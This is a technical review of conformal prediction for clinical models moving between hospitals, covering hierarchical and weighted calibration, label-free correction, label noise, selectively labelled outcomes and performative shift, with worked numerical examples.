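The constant n₀ is the number of patients at which a hospital's own data get half the weight. Take n₀ = 19, and suppose that at some cut-off the pooled miss rate is 4% but a particular hospital's is 12%:

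- **With 6 calibration patients**, w is 6/25, or 24%. The blended miss rate is 0.24 × 12% + 0.76 × 4% = 5.9%. The correction adds 3.6 points, for a total of 9.5%, so the hospital can use this cut-off.
- **With 191 calibration patients**, w is 191/210, or 91%. The blended miss rate is 11.3% and the correction adds 0.5 points, for a total of 11.8%. The hospital needs a more lenient cut-off.

The method treats a high miss rate as mostly chance at the small hospital but mostly real at the large one. If the small hospital's patients are in fact harder to predict, their prediction regions will miss the true answer too often.

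The separate cut-offs have no formal guarantee. Shahid describes the correction as a heuristic, but it matters a lot in practice, since removing it raised the number of failing hospitals to between eight and nine. A guaranteed version gives every hospital the most lenient of all the cut-offs, including the pooled one. Its guarantee holds only on average across patients and assumes that the pooled cut-off is valid. At n₀ = 9, this version produced regions 67 times the size of the tumour.

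The evidence for n₀ = 19 is also a little optimistic, because Shahid chose that value using results on the test patients. The differences between shrinkage and equal averaging are well within the variation across the three random divisions. The model may also do better on these scans than it would on new ones. Its developers trained it on BraTS-2021, which shares scans with the collection Shahid used, and Shahid does not mention removing duplicates.

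The main finding, that pooling can fail at a large hospital, still holds. A hospital with 191 calibration patients has little reason to borrow data, since its own safety term is only half a percentage point. Borrowing makes more sense for the hospital with six patients, which can't calibrate on its own data alone.

### Treating hospitals as a sample

A hospital can get a formal guarantee from other hospitals' data if nothing distinguishes it in advance from those hospitals. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) call this condition hierarchical exchangeability, which means that the hospitals are exchangeable with one another and so are the patients within each hospital.

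Hierarchical conformal prediction gives each calibration hospital the same total weight and divides it equally among that hospital's patients. The new hospital gets the same weight, but its scores are unknown, so the method treats them as infinite. With ten calibration hospitals, each of the 11 hospitals has a weight of 1/11. To reach 90% of the total weight, the threshold must be at least as high as 99% of the known scores (0.9 × 11/10), which makes the prediction sets large. With fewer than nine calibration hospitals, the sets contain every possible answer, even if each hospital has thousands of patients.

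This version does not use any labelled cases from the new hospital. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, extend it to a hospital that has a few. They can't simply add the hospital to the others, because the number of cases it has so far may have nothing to do with how the others came to have theirs. Instead, the method works as follows:

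1. Select reference hospitals that have more cases than the new one.
2. Pick one of them at random, pretend that the new hospital will eventually have the same number of cases, and leave the chosen hospital out of the calibration.
3. Use half of the new hospital's cases to adjust the model's predictions to its patients. Make the same adjustment at every remaining reference hospital, using the same number of cases.
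4. Calibrate on the remaining cases from all these hospitals, treating only the new hospital's missing cases as infinite.

The guarantee still holds exactly for any number of local cases. In a simulation with 20 reference groups of 21 cases each and a 90% target, the original method's intervals had an average width of 33.5. With 20 local cases, the new method reduced this to 13.6, with coverage of 89.3%, a shortfall from the target that chance could explain. Most of the reduction in width came from adjusting the predictions. Without that step, the width was 26.7.

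Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in different parts of California, using 20 reference areas and 20 people from the area of interest. The original method's intervals averaged about $531,000 wide. The new method's averaged about $175,000, with 93.8% coverage, compared with $211,000 when calibrating on the 20 local people alone. With fewer than 20 local people, local calibration produced infinite intervals because it used half of them for training.

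The assumptions are hard to defend for hospitals. The method requires a group's size to be unrelated to its members' characteristics, but specialist centres are often larger and treat different patients. Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations need not have a large effect, but the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the guarantee applies, it holds only on average across possible new hospitals, so coverage at a particular unusual hospital may be poor.

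### Giving similar hospitals more weight

Other methods aim for the right coverage at one target hospital by borrowing mainly from similar hospitals. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, estimate a threshold from the target hospital's own data. They then estimate it again from each of the other hospitals, reweighting that hospital's patients to match the target's mix. The final threshold is a weighted average of these estimates, with less weight on hospitals whose estimate is far from the target's. The hospitals need to share only summary statistics.

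Liu and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the intended level as the samples grow, provided that only hospitals with the same relation between inputs and outcome as the target site get any weight. Their weighting rule is meant to select those hospitals, but it relies on an estimate from the target site's own data, which is unreliable when there are few local cases. The smallest samples in their simulations had 300 patients per site, so the method is not really suited to a clinic with 19.

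They applied it to 3,457 Norwood operations, a heart surgery for children born with heart defects, and predicted missing lengths of stay in four US regions. For one patient in the South, the 80% interval was more than 30 days shorter than the one based on that region's data alone. This would be a useful improvement if coverage held, but an interval's width doesn't measure coverage.

Reweighting has a cost, because a few patients may end up with most of the weight. A common measure is the effective sample size,

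n_eff = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

If 10 of 100 outside patients have a weight of 5 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 33. Coverage then varies about as much as it would with 33 local patients.

Vejling and colleagues point out that earlier federated methods ignored this extra variation. Examples are *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023), which corrects for differences in outcome frequency, and later work by the same group, which corrects for differences in inputs. Vejling and colleagues use the effective sample size both to weight each site and to set the threshold. Average coverage was above 90% on all nine of their datasets, and the typical error was smaller than with local calibration on seven of them.

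This guarantee applies to each site separately, which is what a hospital wants, but it holds only approximately, and only when the samples are large and the weights are accurate. It also requires pure covariate shift.

### Using unlabelled local cases

A hospital's own unlabelled cases come from the right population, so they avoid the problem of unusual hospitals, but someone has to guess their scores. Zhou and colleagues, whose method estimates these scores from a few labelled images, show how errors in the guesses affect coverage. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, average coverage can fall below the target by about

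N/(N + n) × (share of estimated scores below the threshold − share of true scores below it).

With 20 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images, the first factor is almost 1. If 90% of the estimated scores are below the threshold but only 87% of the true ones are, coverage will be about 87%. Adding more unlabelled images makes the threshold more stable but doesn't remove this error.

The guesses helped in the experiments. With ten labelled images from a standard photograph collection, the average distance from the target fell from 6.4 points to 1.1. The method works only for classification. It also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases are drawn independently from the same population, which rules out a clinic that labels only the moles it biopsies.

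### Combining source data with unlabelled local cases

Stable Conformal Prediction (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026, *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*) also uses labelled source data. It learns from the source cohort how a case's inputs affect its likely score, then applies this to the unlabelled local cases to predict the distribution of scores at the new site. It then adjusts the prediction to agree better with the scores of the few labelled local cases. A tuning constant controls how much the result relies on the source data.

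This works best if the relation between inputs and outcome is similar at both sites, but Min and colleagues also limit the damage if it isn't. The user chooses a tolerance around the target coverage. With a 90% target and a tolerance of two percentage points, the source data can move the threshold only within the range between the local thresholds for 88% and 92%. They prove that average coverage is then at least 88%, however misleading the source data are. This guarantee requires only that the local cases are exchangeable.

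The same limit restricts how much the method can help. With 30 labelled cases, a tolerance of two points lets the threshold move only between two neighbouring scores. Min and colleagues tested this setting on images of kidney tissue, with another 1,000 unlabelled local images. The method reduced the standard deviation of the average set size across repeated runs from 0.72 answers to 0.64. When they labelled the 1,000 images and calibrated on those too, it fell to 0.10.

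## Can a site calibrate without any local labels?

A hospital with no labelled cases of its own can set a threshold on labelled cases from the source cohort, then use its own unlabelled cases to correct for differences between the two populations. The correction restores coverage if the populations differ in the way the method assumes, but the hospital can't confirm this from unlabelled cases alone.

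### Weighting source cases by their inputs

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the standard correction, weighted conformal prediction. It assumes covariate shift, so patients with the same inputs must have the same risks at both sites. Each source case gets a weight,

w(x) = how common inputs x are at the deployment site ÷ how common they are in the source cohort.

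Suppose a developer has 100 labelled calibration patients, 80 of them under 60 and 20 older, while the hospital's patients have the opposite mix. If nothing else differs, each younger patient gets a weight of 20/80 = 0.25 and each older one a weight of 80/20 = 4. The weighted calibration set then has the hospital's age mix, since the 80 younger patients count as 20 and the 20 older ones count as 80.

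For a 90% target, the hospital finds the threshold for a new patient as follows:

1. Add the new patient's weight to the combined weight of the calibration patients.
2. Sort the calibration patients by nonconformity score, smallest first.
3. Go up the list, adding weights, until they reach 90% of the total from step 1. The score at that point is the threshold.

The new patient's weight counts towards the total but is left out of the ranked list, because that patient's score is unknown and could be higher than all the others. It serves the same purpose as the "+1" in the ordinary formula. For a new patient aged 70, the total is 104, and the weights of the calibration patients at or below the threshold must add up to at least 93.6. Those above it can therefore have a combined weight of at most 6.4, which allows no more than one older patient. Ordinary conformal prediction would leave nine calibration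 patients above the threshold, and they could all be older. That would be nearly half of the older calibration patients, whose age group makes up most of the hospital's patients.

The guarantee comes from a small change to the ranking argument. If someone shuffled the new patient's file in with those of the 100 calibration patients, an older patient's file would now be 16 times as likely as a younger patient's to be the new one. The weights are these relative chances, so the method gives at least 90% coverage with any number of cases, provided the weights are right.

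Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, resampling the test cases to create a covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2% coverage against a 90% target, compared with 90.8% when the true weights were used.

### The cost of weighting

The developer's 100 patients are worth far fewer than 100 to this hospital. Their effective sample size is

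100² ÷ (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000 ÷ 325 ≈ 31.

The standard deviation of coverage rises from 3.0 percentage points to about 5.2 because 20 older patients have to represent 80% of the hospital's population. The formula for the effective number of cases is only a rule of thumb, but it worked well on the wing data, where ordinary conformal prediction with that number of unshifted cases gave almost the same spread in coverage as the weighted version.

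A hospital that could label about 31 of its own patients would therefore get similar precision without assuming anything about the shift.

The hospital usually has to estimate the weights too, commonly by training a classifier to predict each patient's site from the inputs alone. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers from each site and gives a patient an 80% probability of coming from the hospital, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With estimated weights, coverage on the wing data was 91.0%, but those cases had only five inputs. Barber and colleagues note that the ratio is generally high-dimensional and that the user must know it or approximate it well.

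Errors in the weights can substantially weaken the coverage guarantee. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, prove that under covariate shift these errors lower guaranteed coverage by at most half their average absolute size, with the weights scaled to average 1 in the source cohort. If the hospital estimated weights of 0.5 and 3 instead of 0.25 and 4, the average absolute error would be 0.4, and the guarantee would fall from 90% to 70%. Actual coverage would probably be higher than this worst case.

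Weighting also fails for patients unlike anyone in the source cohort. If the developer had no patients over 80, reweighting the younger ones can't show how the model performs at 85. The classifier becomes nearly certain that such patients are local, so their weights become enormous. At a 90% target, if a new patient's weight exceeds a ninth of the calibration patients' total weight, the prediction set includes every possible answer, so it always contains the right one but is useless.

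Knowing the cause of the shift makes the weights much easier to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine two hospitals that differ only in the proportion of patients with some sensitive yes-or-no characteristic, so the other inputs have the same distribution within each group at both hospitals. The second hospital then needs to disclose only that percentage, and each group's weight is the ratio of its proportions at the two hospitals.

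### Weighting by diagnosis

Under label shift, the weight depends on the diagnosis instead of the inputs. If 30% of the source cohort had a disease and 10% of the hospital's patients do, each sick source patient gets a weight of 10/30 = 0.33 and each healthy one a weight of 90/70 = 1.29. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses these weights in the same way. Since the new patient's diagnosis is unknown, the method computes a separate threshold for each candidate diagnosis, using the weight the patient would have if that diagnosis were correct.

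The hospital doesn't know its own prevalence without labels, but it can estimate it from how often the model flags patients. Suppose the model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in the source cohort, and 17% of the hospital's patients. If π is the hospital's prevalence, then

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.17,

which gives π = 10%. The hospital can put the same estimate into the odds formula to correct its predicted risks.

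This works only if the model flags the same share of sick patients and the same share of healthy patients as before. If a new scanner made the model flag 15% of healthy patients, it would flag 21.5% of all patients, and the hospital would estimate a prevalence of about 16% when the true prevalence was still 10%.

Mondrian calibration is often the better choice for label shift because it needs no weights. If coverage is 90% within each diagnosis, it is 90% overall whatever the prevalence. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this guarantee is exact, while the guarantee with estimated weights holds only in the limit of large samples. However, Mondrian calibration produces larger prediction sets and needs enough source cases of every diagnosis. A developer with a large source cohort may well have those cases even though the hospital doesn't.

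Unlabelled data can also help a hospital choose other groups to calibrate separately. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* finds the measurement whose rate of missing values differs most between sites, then calibrates separately on patients with and without that measurement. On intensive-care records, this cut the largest subgroup coverage gap from 2.8–4.4 percentage points to 1.5–2.1 and changed the size of the prediction sets by less than 1%.

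### What unlabelled cases can't show

Suppose the dermatology clinic's photographs contain more suspicious-looking lesions than the developer's did. Covariate shift and label shift can both explain this, and the unlabelled photographs may fit both explanations equally well. But the clinic should weight by appearance under covariate shift and by diagnosis under label shift.

Concept shift is worse because it can occur without any change in the inputs. If two hospitals have identical patients but diagnose kidney disease by different rules, their unlabelled records look the same. Ai and Ren formally distinguish a change in the inputs, which a hospital can estimate from unlabelled data, from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which it cannot.

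Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proves that a method can guarantee little without labels or further assumptions. A site's photographs could look exactly like the clinic's even if its diagnoses had nothing to do with the photographs and all seven were equally likely. A method given only photographs would return the same sets of diagnoses at both places, so at that site a set of three would include the correct diagnosis three times in seven. To guarantee 90% coverage even there, the sets would have to contain 6.3 of the seven diagnoses on average, as many as sets built from pure-noise scores.

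No real clinic is like that, so the result is no reason to abandon label-free methods. But any such method that produces small prediction sets relies on an assumption about how the model's errors behave at the new site.

### Two tests on hospital and tumour data

Tuwani and Beam ran the broadest clinical test of weighting in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* (2023). Using intensive-care records from a database of 208 US hospitals, they trained models at one hospital at a time and moved each model to the others without using any labels there. The models predicted whether patients would die, which of eight conditions they had, and how many more days they would stay.

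| Task | Transfers below 90% coverage, ordinary | Transfers below 90% coverage, weighted | Average set, ordinary | Average set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (2 answers) | 63% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Conditions (8 labels) | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals. The results don't really establish that, since larger prediction sets raise coverage whatever the type of shift. A classifier could distinguish the hospitals' patients with an average AUROC of 0.94, so many weights were probably extreme, which pushes the method towards including every answer in the set.

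The weighted sets were also close to useless for some tasks. An average of 1.64 answers out of two means that at least 64% of patients got both "dies" and "survives". An interval 34 days wide is little help in predicting how long someone will stay in intensive care.

The ordinary method's failure rates also look worse than they are. If any measured coverage below 90% counts as a failure, chance alone would cause failures nearly half the time, even with no shift. Coverage was sometimes as much as 30 percentage points too low, which is more worrying.

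Weighting made no difference to coverage at the main target of 95% in a study of pancreatic cancer. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, trained a model on 140 tumours to distinguish two subtypes by their gene activity, then tested it on 150 tumours from another research programme. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both had 84.7% coverage, and two other conformal methods had 78.0% and 85.3%.

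One likely reason is that there was little covariate shift to correct. A classifier using the 50 genes that define the subtypes could barely tell the two groups of tumours apart (AUROC 0.58). The labels may have shifted instead. Yasar and colleagues assigned each tumour's subtype by comparing its gene activity with the average in its own group, so the same tumour could have a different label in the other group, which weighting the inputs can't correct.

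Yasar and colleagues attribute the four methods' similar results to a limit set by the shift itself. A simpler explanation for the plateau near 85% is that nearly every prediction set contained exactly one subtype, so coverage could not differ much from the model's accuracy. More lenient thresholds would have raised coverage by adding the second subtype.

The calibration set was also too small for the 95% target. It had 21 tumours, nine of them in the rarer subtype, but setting a separate 95% threshold for each subtype requires at least 19 tumours of each. Yasar and colleagues used a simpler quantile that gives a finite threshold even with too few tumours, so the ordinary method had no 95% guarantee even without a shift. To test whether sample size explained the low coverage, they enlarged the set to 70 tumours. Coverage rose to 93.3% for the 95% target but was only 82.0% for a 90% target.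 That suggests a real shift, although with 150 test tumours, chance could explain part of the shortfall.

Local labels solved the coverage problem. Thresholds set on 37 tumours from the second group gave an average coverage of 98.4% for a 95% target, but about 61% of tumours got a prediction set with both subtypes or neither and would have needed a pathologist. With an 80% target, coverage was 89.3% and only 6.5% of tumours would have needed a pathologist.

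### Thresholds with a safety margin

A hospital can make its threshold lenient enough to maintain its target coverage under any shift up to a chosen size, without estimating the actual shift. If it knew that coverage could fall by at most five points, it could aim for 95% and be sure of at least 90%.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, work this out for several measures of distance between distributions. One of them is ρ, half the average of (w − 1)² over the source cohort, where w is again the ratio of how common something is at the two sites. If a threshold covers a share β of the source cohort, its coverage at the new site is at least

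β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

In the example with older and younger patients, (w − 1)² averages 2.25, so ρ is 1.125. To guarantee 90% coverage at the new site, the threshold has to cover 99.6% of the source cohort. The hospital would need more than 240 source cases to compute a finite threshold that strict, whereas 100 were enough for weighting. The margin is this large because it protects against every shift of that size, including ones in which the hospital's patients are all harder to predict, while weighting corrects only for the change in age.

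The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require covariate shift or label shift. But someone has to choose ρ without seeing the true answers' scores at the new site. Cauchois and colleagues offer what they call a heuristic way to estimate a plausible value from the data. If the real shift is larger than the chosen value, the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

Ai and Ren combine the two approaches. They weight the source cases to correct for the change in inputs, then add a margin only for a possible change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Less of the margin is then spent on differences that the hospital can measure. The remaining ρ is still a guess, so it may be most sensible to try several values and see how large a change the prediction sets can allow for before they become useless.

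### Guessing the missing scores

A model's output for an unlabelled case includes a score for every possible answer, so the true answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest of these. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use this to bound the unknown distribution of the true answers' scores at the new site.

One method computes an upper limit on the coverage lost to the shift, averaged over all possible coverage targets, and weights the source cases to make this limit as small as possible. It uses optimal transport to measure the distance between two distributions, which is how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

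Because the lowest and highest scores can be very far apart, a second version replaces them with two guesses. One is the score of an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities, as if those were correct. The other is the score of an answer drawn completely at random, as if the model's predictions carried no information. In the experiments, the true distribution usually lay between the two, but nothing guarantees this.

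The table shows this second version's coverage against a 90% target, with the average number of answers per set in brackets. The photographs had 1,000 possible labels, and Correia and Louizos used versions with added blur, noise and similar damage.

| Images | No correction | Estimated input weights | Optimal transport | Optimal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 79.6% (24) | 80.3% (26) | 88.2% (46) | 90.0% (52) |
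| Photographs, mild damage | 78.7% (3) | 84.0% (5) | 94.8% (29) | 89.8% (11) |
| Photographs, severe damage | 29.8% (3) | 48.2% (29) | 84.0% (266) | 89.7% (339) |

The method clearly beat estimated input weights, but its coverage was too high under mild damage and too low under severe damage. A hospital would not know which had happened. Correia and Louizos also warn that the correction can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift. They advise checking for shift first, which is hard to do well without labels.

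A cruder option is to calibrate on pseudo-labels, where the hospital treats the model's top answer for each unlabelled case as if it were true. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) shows why this tends to fail. The top answer always has the lowest score, so the threshold comes out too strict. With the paper's score, which compares an answer with its strongest rival, each set contains at most one answer, so coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy.

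On small photographs with 100 classes and a mild shift, calibrating with pseudo-labels gave 42% coverage against an 80% target, while keeping the source threshold gave 75%.

Siahkali and colleagues improve on this by giving random labels to the cases where the model is least certain, which loosens the threshold. They choose how many cases to relabel by testing the procedure on labelled source data. Coverage in the same experiment rose to 93%, but the sets averaged 15 answers, compared with about six when the threshold was set on labelled shifted images. On severely shifted images of handwritten digits, coverage was still only 53%.

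Their theory also assumes that each class is as common at one site as at the other, and that inputs within a class differ only by a limited amount between sites. The first assumption fails for most moves between hospitals. Zhou and colleagues' method corrects guessed scores with a few labelled local images, which give at least some evidence of how the model errs at the new site.

### Learning from paired scans

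A hospital that replaces a scanner has a better option, because it can scan some patients on both machines. Doula uses these pairs, which need no labels, to train a network that converts old scans into the style of the new machine. The network then converts old scans that already have labels, and the hospital can compute a threshold on the converted scans.

The converted scans won't match real ones perfectly, so Doula lowers the allowed error rate to compensate. It measures the largest gap between the distributions of the model's confidence on converted and real scans, then subtracts that gap from the allowed error rate. If the gap is three percentage points, a hospital with a 90% coverage target aims for 93%.

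The gap must include an allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 unlabelled scans of each kind and 95% confidence, the allowance alone is 9.4 points, nearly all of a 10% error rate. With 10,000 of each it falls to 3.0 points, but few hospitals would scan that many patients twice.

Doula tested the method on artificially damaged photographs and on satellite images, where the pairs were radar and ordinary pictures of the same places. Across 328 settings, thresholds from converted images gave coverage more than one percentage point below the target in only 11. The safety correction restored coverage in all 11 and made the sets 1.82 times as large on average. On the satellite images, where the correction wasn't needed, it raised coverage from about 90% to 99% and the average set size from 1.0 answers to 2.5.

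The central assumption is that confidence drops when accuracy does. But a neural network can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on unfamiliar images, and then the two confidence distributions could match even though coverage had fallen. Paired scans reduce some of the uncertainty about how the images changed, but they can't show whether the new site's doctors would label them the same way.

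### Detecting an unfamiliar site, and the six-image claim

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) recommends detecting when a certificate can't be trusted instead of trying to repair it without labels. The preprint studies models that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina, using three public collections from different cameras and populations. Conformal risk control was supposed to limit the average share of vessel pixels missed to 15%. When the cut-off from one collection was applied to a harder one, the model missed 27%.

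Weighting did not help. A classifier could tell the collections apart perfectly (AUROC 1.00), so the weights had no effective upper limit and no useful cut-off remained. Correcting the pixel probabilities with an increasing function, such as Platt scaling, did not change the marked region or its miss rate.

The proposed method, SHARC, uses unlabelled images to flag sites outside the range of the calibration data, and controls the miss rate only on the cases it accepts. SHARC would have caught the failures in the study. It can't detect a site with familiar images but different labelling habits, and it could reject a site over a harmless change of camera.

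The preprint also reports that as few as six labelled local images restored a valid and informative certificate at both shifted sites. Six is the smallest number that can work, because with five images the 1/(n + 1) that conformal risk control adds to the miss rate is 16.7%, already above the 15% limit. With six it is 14.3%, so the average miss rate on those six images has to be below 1%.

Because the sample is small, the hospital would need a far more lenient cut-off than a 15% limit normally requires. The resulting region can still be useful if the model separates vessels from background well, as it apparently did here, but this result is weak evidence about other tasks.

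The certificate also holds only on average over possible sets of six images, the weakness that Kladny and colleagues criticise. Ordinary prediction sets with an 85% target also need at least six calibration images, and 18% of calibration sets of that size would give coverage below 75%.

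## When does a local calibration set fail to represent future patients?

A calibration set drawn from a hospital's own patients can still fail to represent its future patients. Staff may have labelled the easiest cases or made labelling mistakes, and the patients or their care may have changed since the data were collected. The coverage guarantee then no longer holds.

### A head CT study with thousands of local exams

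Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of California, Berkeley, ran into one of these problems with head CT scans. They started with an existing neural network that estimates the probability that each slice of a scan shows a serious abnormality, such as bleeding or a tumour. A further step combines the slice probabilities into one probability for the whole exam.

The researchers wanted to sort exams for the radiologists, so they computed two cut-offs instead of prediction sets. Exams above the upper cut-off are high-risk, exams below the lower one are low-risk, and the rest are uncertain, meaning the model assigns them to neither group. The researchers wanted at least 90% of the high-risk exams to be abnormal (the positive predictive value) and at least 95% of the low-risk exams to be normal (the negative predictive value). They chose the cut-offs with a version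 of learn-then-test.

One study calibrated a model on about 3,000 of 9,122 consecutive exams and tested it on the rest. A single cut-off with a negative predictive value of 95% produced 233 false positives, 45% of its positive calls. Using two cut-offs produced only 8 false positives, 5% of the positive calls, but left 14% of exams classed as uncertain.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. The percentages imply that positive calls fell from about 520 to about 160, and the true abnormalities among them from about 285 to about 150. The remaining abnormalities moved to the uncertain or low-risk group. That suits a hospital that wants radiologists to read the most urgent scans first, but not one that expects the high-risk group to contain nearly every abnormality.

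The researchers then tested the calibrated cut-offs on 827 other consecutive exams from the same hospital. The guarantee for positive calls held, but the negative predictive value fell below its target. A text-matching program had extracted the larger collection's labels from routine radiology reports, and a senior neuroradiologist had checked them. A neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience had labelled the 827 exams by closely examining the scans.

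The researchers blame abnormalities that the routine labels missed. Suppose 70 of 1,000 low-risk exams show an abnormality, but the routine reports mention only 40 of them. The hospital would measure a negative predictive value of 96% and think it had met its target, but the true value would be 93%.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody labelled the same exams in both ways. The patients may also have differed. A sorting rule that a neuroradiologist wrote by hand had a positive predictive value of 92% on the 827 exams and 70% on the larger collection, and the researchers attribute the gap to a population shift.

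The network came from the same hospital system, so the study tests recalibration but not transfer between institutions. A hospital that imports a model would have the same problem with its labels, in addition to any shift from the source cohort.

### Which labelling errors do harm

Many errors in calibration labels raise coverage. A careless error usually gives an image a label to which the model assigns a very low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on one person's labels, which differed from the majority label of about 50 people on roughly 5% of the images. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

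Missed diagnoses tend to have the opposite effect and make the threshold too strict. The radiologist and the model can both classify a faint bleed as normal, so the wrong label matches the model's wrong answer and the case gets a low score. In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues changed 5% of the labels by moving cases from the rarest classes to the most common one, and coverage fell below the target.

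They describe this kind of error as "not uncommon in medical applications", but still conclude that calibrating on noisy labels is generally safe. That advice seems too relaxed for a hospital looking for rare abnormalities. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves that label errors can raise or lower coverage, depending on how they affect the scores.

Average coverage can't fall by more than the share of labels that are wrong. If 2% are wrong, a 90% guarantee still ensures at least 88%. But if only 4% of exams are abnormal, that 2% could mean that half of the abnormal exams were labelled normal, and coverage for patients with abnormalities could be far lower. A hospital with limited time to check labels would therefore do well to have a second expert reread some of the cases labelled normal.

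### Which patients get a label

The head CT study used consecutive exams, the simplest protection against choosing cases by convenience. A busy clinic might use only patients who came on weekdays, or only cases whose diagnosis everyone agreed on. Leaving out unclear cases is especially tempting, and it reduces coverage the most because those cases usually have the highest nonconformity scores. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients are unclear cases and it calibrates only on the others. If the threshold covers 90% of clear cases and 60% of unclear ones, overall coverage is 84%.

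Some outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors decided to test further. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with chest pain and a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, 50 have a heart problem that the ECG can't detect. Because of their symptoms or blood results, doctors send 40 of them for further tests, along with 95 of the other 950 patients. The problem is then present in 40 of the 135 tested patients (about 30%) and 10 of the 865 untested patients (about 1%). A hospital that calibrated on the tested patients would estimate a 30% risk for patients with chest pain and a normal ECG.

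Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer found signs of this effect in an emergency department (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would get a stent or bypass surgery, with AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770.

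The researchers then used the same models to predict major cardiac events within 30 days for patients who had received neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The AUROCs were between 0.381 and 0.478. A value below 0.5 means patients with higher predicted risks tended to do better than those with lower ones.

Some of this reversal could come from the change of outcome, since untested patients have no stent or bypass to predict. But models trained on three kinds of heart attack had AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.709 for the same patients and events, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310. That pattern fits the explanation well. The study measured ranking, not coverage, but a hospital that calibrated on catheterised patients would build the same bias into its threshold.

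Reweighting by the model's inputs can't correct this, because the doctors used information that isn't among those inputs. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based on the inputs did not prevent the reversal, but weights that included the doctors' extra information did. A hospital without a record of that information would need to find out what happened to some of its untested patients.

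### Several records from one patient

Hospital databases often hold many records for the same person. If one of 20 patients supplies 100 of a clinic's 200 photographs, the threshold depends heavily on that patient. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) points out that several observations per patient break exchangeability.

The simplest repair is to pick one record at random from each patient and calibrate on those 20. This wastes data, and the result depends on which records are drawn. Dunn and colleagues recommend repeating the draw and combining the results if the user needs a coverage guarantee. If the user can accept coverage that becomes correct only as samples grow large, they prefer a method that pools all the records.

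The weighting method in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* also works here, with patients in place of hospitals. The paper points out that repeated measurements of an outcome, though awkward, are also useful because they show how much the outcome varies when the inputs stay the same.

All these methods are designed to provide coverage for a new patient. A clinic whose future cases are mostly return visits may care more about coverage per visit, which gives more weight to patients who come often.

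### Care that changes because of the model

When doctors act on a model's predictions, the hospital can lose the labels it needs to check them. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied models that flag blood tests with predictable results so that doctors can skip them. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital gets results only for the tests that were hard to predict. They simulated this with Stanford records and found that the AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% below the true value. A hospital might therefore switch off a good model, or recalibrate it on the hard cases and get needlessly large prediction sets.

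One proposal is to withhold a small random share of the alerts. If the hospital withholds 5%, each withheld case represents 20 cases. The hospital chose the 5% itself, so it knows the weights exactly and could also use them for weighted conformal prediction. However, the estimates become less precise. If 400 of 1,000 orders would trigger an alert, the hospital gets results for about 20 of them and for the other 600 orders, and the effective sample size after weighting is only about 116. Withholding alerts is fairly harmless when they advise skipping a blood test, but it could harm patients when they warn of a dangerous infection.

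A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If its warnings lead to earlier antibiotics, patients with the same readings will do better than before, and calibration cases from before the launch will overstate their risk. Researchers call this performative shift. A hospital that keeps the model fixed can recalibrate on patients treated since the launch, which works as long as doctors keep responding to the model in the same way. Retraining the model makes the problem harder, because each new version may change care again.

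Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, analyse repeated retraining. It may eventually reach an equilibrium, a model that is the best choice for the population that its own use creates. They prove that a hospital close to this point, which calibrates on new cases after fixing its model, has

coverage at equilibrium ≥ 1 − α − Lε.

Here ε is the distance between the hospital's model and the equilibrium model, and L measures how strongly the population responds to a change of model. Replacing one model with another changes the population, in total variation distance, by at most L times the distance between the models. If L is 0.5 and ε is 0.04, the guarantee falls by two percentage points.

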